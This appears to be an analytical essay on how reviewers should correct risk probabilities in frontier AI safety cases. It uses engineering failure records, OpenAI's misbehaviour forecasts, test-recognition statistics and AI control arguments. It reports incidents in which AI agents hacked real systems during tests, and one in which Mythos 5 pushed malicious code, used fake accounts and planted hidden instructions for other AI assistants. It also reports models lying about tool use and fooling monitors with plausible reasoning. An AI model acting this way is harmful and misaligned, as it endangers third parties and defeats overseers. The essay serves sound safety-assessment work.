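Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at deliberately evading oversight. The evidence comes from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, which makes it a possible source of what engineers call common-cause failure.

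Anthropic also claims to have thought of enough ways for a catastrophe to happen. It lists eight, including a model that copies itself to outside computers and one that poisons the training data of its successors. WASH-1400 expressed similar confidence that it had not overlooked any important reactor accident. thezvi rejects Anthropic's claim, because showing that eight anticipated dangers are under control is little evidence that an unexpected one would be. The eight pathways involve intentional harm, but thezvi points to a 2026 incident at OpenAI that led to the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the damage in that incident was incidental to what the AI was trying to do.

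Anthropic also argues that a model would have to attempt something harmful many times to succeed, and that the company's monitoring would catch at least one attempt. As with backup safeguards, this argument holds only if the misses are independent of one another. A monitor that cannot detect a certain type of attempt will miss every attempt of that type, however many the model makes.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that detection can be slow. In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and gave them a real connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The search missed the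 fourth, which happened in January and came to light only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious, which is some reassurance.

A safeguard can also be off while everyone assumes it is on. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Any safety argument that assumed the filters covered all traffic was wrong for that period, however small its estimated probability.

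Taken together, Anthropic's claims imply that the risk from misalignment is "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" because it had become less certain of its reasoning. This rating allows for the chance that its argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues recommend, but Anthropic doesn't put a number on that chance.

### Forecasts of ChatGPT's misbehaviour

OpenAI has published numerical forecasts that readers can check. Its June 2026 announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, introduced a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details.

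Researchers remove identifying information from real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Another model then grades each response for 20 types of misbehaviour, and the share of bad responses is the forecast rate of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of real conversations with the new model.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, and revised them on 20 April, after the release but before any member had seen the results. The table gives ten of the 20 types, as rates per 100,000 responses.

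| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
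| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |

The 20 forecasts were much more accurate than those in the electronics handbooks. Fifteen were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and 19 were within a factor of four. Twelve were too optimistic, seven were too pessimistic and one was exactly right. The geometric mean of the gap ratios is 1.5. Across all 20 types combined, the observed total was 18% above the forecast total.

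But much of this accuracy comes from GPT-5.4 behaving a lot like the model before it. Assuming that no rate would change would have given predictions within a factor of two for 13 of the 20 types, with a worst error of about fivefold. The simulation did no better overall than this assumption on the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. But it was closer for eight of the 11 types whose rate changed by at least half, where a forecast is most useful.

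OpenAI also keeps sets of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, but these were poor at predicting change. Over three releases, there were 13 large changes in the rate of banned content. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so for seven.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team traced most of its large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and calculated that without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The 787's nail test, which GS Yuasa ran on an unearthed battery, had the same kind of flaw. OpenAI has since corrected one of the differences, but has not yet published results showing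 how much this helped.

The team also made a copying error, recording the previous model's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the simulation look better than it was. The team found and disclosed the error after seeing the results.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so the comparison cannot reveal errors it makes in both. If it misses half of all lies each time, the gap ratio will still be 1. The ratios measure how well the simulation predicts the grader's count, which may differ from the true amount of misbehaviour. Some of the grading also depends on the model's written reasoning, and future models may write out their reasoning less openly.

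Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. When the team repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Rare failures

A simulation of this size provides little evidence about rare failures. With about 700,000 responses, Williams and colleagues could rule out new types of misbehaviour only if they were more common than about 1 in 35,000 responses. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such failure, while a product with a billion conversations a day would produce 100 of them daily.

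In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so every question has some probability, however small, of producing a harmful answer. They estimate this probability for each question in a sample, then look at how the highest estimate grows as the sample gets larger.

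In a simplified, invented example, the most dangerous of 10 questions might have a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer. The most dangerous of 100 might have a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 1,000 a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the trend continued, the most dangerous of a million questions would produce a harmful answer one time in ten. A test that asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have produced no harmful answers.

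Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts can predict when various kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, will appear across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they tested. This is an advance on counting failures. The method still assumes that a trend continues beyond the data, as Butler and Finelli's estimates for software bugs did, but it extrapolates much less far. It also can't account for kinds of questions that are missing from the sample.

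### When a model recognises a test

Language models can often detect that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled 99% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The standard tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

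The model was less likely to bring up the possibility of a test unprompted than to recognise a test when asked. In tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own), the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test 27% of the time, compared with about 1 in 5,600 real conversations.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, test results can understate how often it fails in use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 20% of the situations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, evaluators will observe a failure rate of 2%. If it misclassifies 5% of real situations as tests, the failure rate in use will be 19%, more than nine times the rate observed in tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make evaluators more confident in the 2% figure without bringing it closer to the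 rate in use.

After testing two newer Claude models for sabotage of safety research, AISI said it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity challenges that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and some of the agents had attacked systems outside the simulation.

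eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* gives the total as 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm that resulted.

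Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. The 95% interval is roughly 10% to 36%, if the runs were independent. The first search of about 141,000 transcripts from Anthropic's own tests had found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, but they aren't strictly comparable because the models, the tasks and the definition of an incident all differed, and Anthropic's agents had been told they had no internet access. How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on what people ask it to do and what tools they give it.

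AISI was at first unsure whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real (AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, calls this "uncertain"). The model had referred to them as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this mistaken belief mattered.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it about the situation.

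With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked about its situation, that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the task. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An evaluator who relied only on the model's answers would usually have predicted that it would stop.

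Each replay began when the model was already about to attack, so the attack rates do not show how often models would attack in ordinary use. The difference between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is the more important result, and other models showed it too. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the difference was clear in just three models.

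Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training teaches a model to answer questions about harm correctly without having the same effect on what it does during a long, difficult task. They found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad reasoning. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic concluded that in one of its own incidents, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify what it did. If so, the chance of catching at least one of many attempts is lower than it would be if each attempt had an independent chance of being caught.

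In this incident, Mythos 5 treated a real situation as a simulation and behaved badly. Evaluators usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test, but the incident shows that a model can also mislead them by mistaking a real situation for a test. AISI's researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model's output describes the situation as unreal.

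Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. AISI's researchers think awareness may account for part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

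### No test yet of a severe claim

OpenAI's 20 blind forecasts cover one model in one product over two weeks. Its researchers made 40 similar comparisons for two earlier models, but only after the results were available. Categories such as extremism and help with violent wrongdoing count unacceptable responses, not any harm that followed. The data also exclude business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they provide little evidence about agents that can act on other people's systems. Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices concern more direct harm, but there are no published predictions to compare them with.

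None of these comparisons tests a claimed probability of catastrophe. The July incident came a month after Anthropic graded the risk from Mythos 5 as "very low", but it was not a catastrophe and so doesn't show that the grade was wrong. Anthropic later raised its grade to "low". In the system card for its next models, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures of such incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had not yet examined AISI's transcripts at that point.

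The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 10% a year, the chance of four weeks without one would be 99%. Weeks of public use are much better evidence about common, milder failures, because so many users would probably have noticed them.

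## What correction, if any, should be applied to a probability in an AI safety case?

AI developers still describe the risk of catastrophe mostly in words, so reviewers have few probabilities to correct. If a developer did claim that its model had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance of causing a severe accident in a year, a reviewer who knew the failure records of rockets and reactors might want to raise either figure. Whether that is justified depends on how closely AI resembles those systems.

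### Does the engineering record carry over?

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that when a complex system has little or no operating experience, the risk missing from the calculation is typically about four times the calculated risk. They attribute the missing risk to conditions such as schedule pressure and new technology, which are also present in AI development. AI developers compete to release new models and improve them largely by scaling up earlier ones. They also connect models to tools and to one another in combinations that have almost no operating history.

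No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody has been able to learn from one what the assessments leave out. A clean record can also increase the danger. Starbuck and Milliken (cited by Benjamin and colleagues) argue that 24 successful Shuttle flights made NASA so confident that it kept fine-tuning the design until Challenger broke apart.

In other ways, AI is much easier to test than a rocket. A developer can run a model millions of times before releasing it, every copy is identical, and engineers can change a faulty model within days. Most of OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT's misbehaviour were within a factor of two of the observed rate, which suggests that predictions of common failures need little correction.

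Probabilities of rare and severe failures are harder to correct, partly because AI failures, unlike a valve's, can be deliberate. People search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and a misaligned model might choose when to misbehave. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested models repeatedly on the same prompts. For the JailbreakBench set of harmful requests, it found a 90% probability that at least one request defeated the model's safeguards more than 98% of the time. An average failure rate is a poor estimate of the risk from an attacker who has found that request.

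Each new version also makes earlier tests less useful. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates the effect for self-driving cars, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, then assumes the worst case consistent with them. In one example, 69 million miles without a death are just enough to show that a car is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is 99% sure that an update hasn't made the car more dangerous, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. That is more than the original version needed, because doubt about the update also lowers the assessor's confidence that the car meets its design target, from 90% to as little as 70%.

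An AI model may recognise when it is being tested, a problem that rockets don't have. Suppose evaluators are 95% sure that a model fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks, both in tests and in use, and think there is a 5% chance that it recognises every test and never fails one. The model then passes 3,000 tests in a row. A model with the 1 in 1,000 failure rate would have about a 5% chance of doing this, while a model that recognises every test would be certain to. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the model recognises tests rises from 5% to 51%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports a related effect in software whose test results are not independent. In some circumstances, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few.

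Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want AI developers to adopt much more of safety engineering, including its practice of recording hazards and decisions throughout a system's life. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of choices engineers made during development, not because the aircraft don't crash when tested. But they expect many of the field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. Similarly, the reasons engineers' claims went wrong apply to AI, but the size of their errors may not, because the figures come mostly from rockets and reactors that nobody was trying to make fail.

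### Two claims, seven methods

The table below applies seven methods to the 1 in 100 claim and the 1 in a million claim. The factors of 5 and 10 come from NASA's guidance for new systems. The allowance for a wrong argument uses a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and a 10% chance of an accident if it is. The other methods need inputs that don't exist for AI, so the table uses borrowed or invented ones:

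- The blend gives equal weight to the claim and to the 1 in 10 failure rate of new American rockets, and treats a year of use like one flight.
- The claim limit is 1 in 10,000, which a nuclear standard suggests for software, and treats a year like one demand.
- The last row ignores the developer's argument and uses only tests, assuming 300 simulated years of use without an accident.

| Method | Claim of 1 in 100 | Result | Claim of 1 in a million | Result |
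|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| Factor of 5 | 5 × 0.01 | 1 in 20 | 5 × 0.000001 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Factor of 10 | 10 × 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 10 × 0.000001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Allowance for a wrong argument | 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 92 | 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Blend with early rockets | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 1 in 18 | 0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 1 in 20 |
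| Claim limit | Already above the limit | 1 in 100 | Raised to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failure-free tests only | 3/300 | 1 in 100 | 3/300 | 1 in 100 |

No method raises the 1 in 100 claim by more than a factor of 10, but the blend raises the 1 in a million claim by a factor of 50,000. Strictly, the factors of 5 and 10 don't apply to either claim, because Benjamin and colleagues restrict them to full probabilistic risk assessments, and the best-documented AI safety cases contain nothing comparable.

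### Why one factor cannot serve both claims

If analysts have missed a way for a model to cause an accident, the probability of that accident doesn't depend on the number they wrote down. Multiplying their claim by a fixed factor assumes instead that the error grows in proportion to the claim. In the table, the allowance for a wrong argument adds about 0.001 to both claims, which raises the 1 in 100 claim by 9% and the 1 in a million claim about a thousandfold. Multiplying the 1 in 100 claim by 1,000 would give 10, but a probability can't exceed 1.

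The same formula can show how likely the argument must be to be wrong for a factor of 5 to be the right correction. If a wrong argument means a 10% chance of an accident, multiplying the 1 in 100 claim by 5 is correct only if the argument has a 44% chance of being wrong. For the 1 in a million claim, that chance would have to be 1 in 25,000. There is no obvious reason why the developer claiming the lower probability would have such a better argument.

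A reviewer could apply both corrections. Multiplying the claimed probability by 5 adds four times its value, and the allowance for a wrong argument adds about 0.001, so the two corrections are equal when the claim is 1 in 4,000. The factor of 5 matters more for probabilities well above that and hardly at all for those well below it. For the 1 in a million claim, adding it to the allowance changes the result only from 1 in 999 to 1 in 995. Using both counts some errors twice, since an omitted scenario is one way for an argument to be wrong, but this makes little difference to either claim here.

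### How far the answers move

| Changed input | Claim of 1 in 100 | Claim of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Argument wrong 0.1% of the time, 1% chance of an accident if so | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Argument wrong 10% of the time, 10% chance of an accident if so | 1 in 53 | 1 in 100 |
| Blend with past reactors (330 accidents per million years) | 1 in 190 | 1 in 6,000 |
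| Claim limit of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Claim limit of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 failure-free years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 3,000 failure-free years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The test-only results are the same in both columns because they don't use the developer's claim. With the other methods, the corrected probability for the 1 in 100 claim is fairly stable, although blending the claim with the reactor record makes the model look safer than the developer claims. For the 1 in a million claim, the corrected probability depends almost entirely on the reviewer's inputs. Varying the two numbers in the allowance for a wrong argument changes the result by a factor of about 900, and assuming a 10% chance of error, which is easy to defend for a new system, makes it nearly as high as for the 1 in 100 claim.

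In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much confidence a safety case deserves. This confidence is separate from the probability claimed in the case, just as a forecaster might predict sunshine and add that 19 out of 20 such forecasts come true. They examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the claim, a reviewer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues think that would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of them.

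If 95% confidence means a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, the claimed probability of 1 in a million rises to about 1 in 200. Possible errors would add no more than another 1 in a million only if the argument had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong, or 1 in 700,000 for each of its seven components. This standard is probably too strict, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion and a developer can offer several independent arguments. Even so, nobody could justify that much confidence by judgement alone.

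### What tests can add

A million test runs are too few to check a claim of 1 in a million per year, because the claim covers a whole year of use. By the rule of three, directly supporting it takes about 3 million simulated years without an accident, compared with 300 for the 1 in 100 claim. If a model performs a million tasks a year, and each carries the same risk, the 1 in a million claim requires 3 trillion tasks and the 1 in 100 claim requires 300 million. No realistic test could include 3 trillion tasks, but 300 million might be possible if the tasks were short and someone could check the results.

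Repeating the same tests also does little to show how often a model would fail on other prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts. If none had been harmful, the failure rate on those 90 prompts would probably have been below 1 in 3,000. But because the test included only 90 different prompts, up to 1 in 30 other prompts might still have produced harmful responses.

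Conservative Bayesian inference lets a reviewer combine tests with other evidence. Suppose the reviewer has confidence θ, before any tests, that the failure probability is at or below a design target ε. The number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence that it is at or below a higher value p is then about

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The next table assumes a design target 100 times lower than each claim.

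| Confidence before testing | Trials for 1 in 100 | Trials for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 520 | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 300 | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 75 | 750,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Strong evidence from elsewhere can therefore cut the testing by three-quarters, while weak evidence increases it. A reviewer who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests, because they have already assumed the conclusion. For an AI model, most of the initial confidence would have to come from the safety argument itself, so the method can't support a 1 in a million claim if that argument is in doubt. It is more promising for the 1 in 100 claim, where 75 realistic simulated years of testing might be feasible.

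Starting assumptions that look neutral can be generous to the system being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) starts from the common assumption that every failure probability is equally likely. Under that assumption, 4,602 successes in a row give 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will also succeed. A reviewer who accepts the assumption only in rough outline, and takes the worst case consistent with that outline, needs between 39,000 and 47,000 successes for the same confidence. If one failure occurs, the first requirement rises to about 9,200 and the second to between 52,000 and 63,000.

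Cautious statistics don't make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. In their invented log, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only the number of mistakes, an assessor couldn't tell how many were dangerous. They found that even deliberately cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Records from AI monitors have the same weakness if they don't distinguish false alarms from missed attacks.

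### Objections to correcting a claim

A correction can double-count uncertainty if the developer's figure already includes a margin for it. Suppose a developer estimates the risk at 1 in 5 million but claims 1 in a million to leave a margin. A reviewer who then multiplies by 5 gets 1 in 200,000, which is 25 times the original estimate. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" included something like a margin, because the company had become less certain of its reasoning. Reviewers should therefore ask for the estimate without any margin, and apply a margin in only one place. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the margin in the limit by setting the threshold where a model adds "substantial" rather than "severe" risk.

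Double counting is mainly a problem for multipliers. With an allowance for a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the result is about 1 in 1,000 whether the developer claims 1 in a million or 1 in 5 million. The objection that developers will shade their claims also applies mainly to multipliers. If developers expect a reviewer to multiply by 5, they can divide by 5 first and cancel the correction, but this doesn't help them against a claim limit or an allowance for a wrong argument. They could still make the argument look stronger than it is, so someone outside the company should choose the inputs.

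A reviewer who reports 0.00100099 can fairly be accused of false precision. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends ranges, so an evaluator might put a model's chance of giving inaccurate information at 25% to 50% instead of 40%. But a reviewer who uses a range still has to make a decision. If they think that 1 in 91,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are equally plausible, the average is about 1 in 270, and nearly all of it comes from the highest value. A reviewer who leaves the claim uncorrected is no more modest, because they are in effect assuming that the argument can't be wrong in any way that matters.

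The lack of a defensible reference class is a more serious objection, and it nearly rules out blending for now. Blending changes the 1 in a million claim to 1 in 20 if the reference class is rockets and to 1 in 6,000 if it is reactors, and neither is much like an AI model. A reviewer might do better with a reference class of AI safety arguments. Some of their assumptions will turn out to be false, as with the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Checking many such assumptions a year after developers made them would give a rough error rate for the arguments, but not the rate of catastrophes.

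Correcting the total probability can also hide which part of the argument is weak. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as a large amount of paperwork stating that the aircraft was safe but missing obvious risks. Multiplying its probabilities by 5 would not have revealed those risks.

Reviewers can correct the parts of a probability estimate before correcting the total. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an invented example of a caregiving robot with three layers of safeguards, which fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. If they failed independently, all three would fail together 0.04% of the time. The paper instead assumes a rate of 0.4%, ten times as high, for a system whose layers partly rely on the same language model. The developer can also see from this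 correction that at least one layer should work without the shared model.

### Should a safety case give a probability at all?

Some researchers doubt that a safety case needs to state a probability, although none of those discussed here would forbid it. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt proposes that companies publish the evidence for and against danger, and considers it acceptable for the report to make no specific claim about the level of risk. Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to write serious safety cases for the most worrying risks, and thinks that trying to write one pushes researchers into arguing that a model is safe. The essay also gives a strong counterargument, that developers should bear the burden of proof. Where evidence is scarce, readers may take a report that finds no compelling sign of danger as permission to go ahead.

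Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method they used, think it may often be impossible to get reliable absolute values for confidence in an argument. Barrett and colleagues still found that trying to get these values could improve a safety case, because it makes people look for specific doubts. Feakins and colleagues note that most AI safety cases are qualitative, and that safety engineers accept qualitative arguments too.

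These are good reasons not to rely on a probability alone, but weaker reasons to leave it out. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, they may disagree about whether to release the model without realising why. Publishing a range of probabilities, with the evidence behind it, would avoid this misunderstanding without implying an exact estimate.

### What a reviewer should ask first

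The right correction depends on what the number is and where it came from, so a reviewer should settle these questions before choosing one:

1. What counts as a failure, and over how much use? A rate that looks tiny per query can mean many failures a day in a popular product.
2. Is the number an estimate, an upper bound or a requirement, and does it already include a margin? If it is only a requirement, there is nothing to correct, because nobody has estimated the risk.
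3. Which version of the model does it describe? An update can weaken the evidence from earlier tests, even if the developer meant it to make the model safer.
4. What kinds of use does it assume? Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, estimate reliability for a stated mix of tasks, each in a fresh session. They warn that their method doesn't suit agents, whose earlier actions affect later ones.
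5. What did the developer leave out, and why? *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, suggests that every risk report include a section called "Risks Not Considered".
6. How much experience could have proved the claim wrong? Ten years of use would be expected to produce 0.00001 accidents if the 1 in a million claim were right, and only 0.01 if the true risk were a thousand times higher, so a clean record could hardly tell the two apart.
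7. Which safeguards, tests or arguments could fail for the same reason? If they all depend on the model being unable to deceive its monitors, the reviewer should treat them as a single safeguard.
8. Could the model have recognised the tests? If so, the reviewer needs evidence from real use or from tests that the model can't tell apart from it.
9. If the argument is wrong, what would still prevent an accident? A chatbot without access to tools may have little chance of causing one, so even a poor argument adds little risk. An agent that can change its developer's own security systems may have nothing else to stop it, and a 1% chance of error could then outweigh everything else in the calculation.
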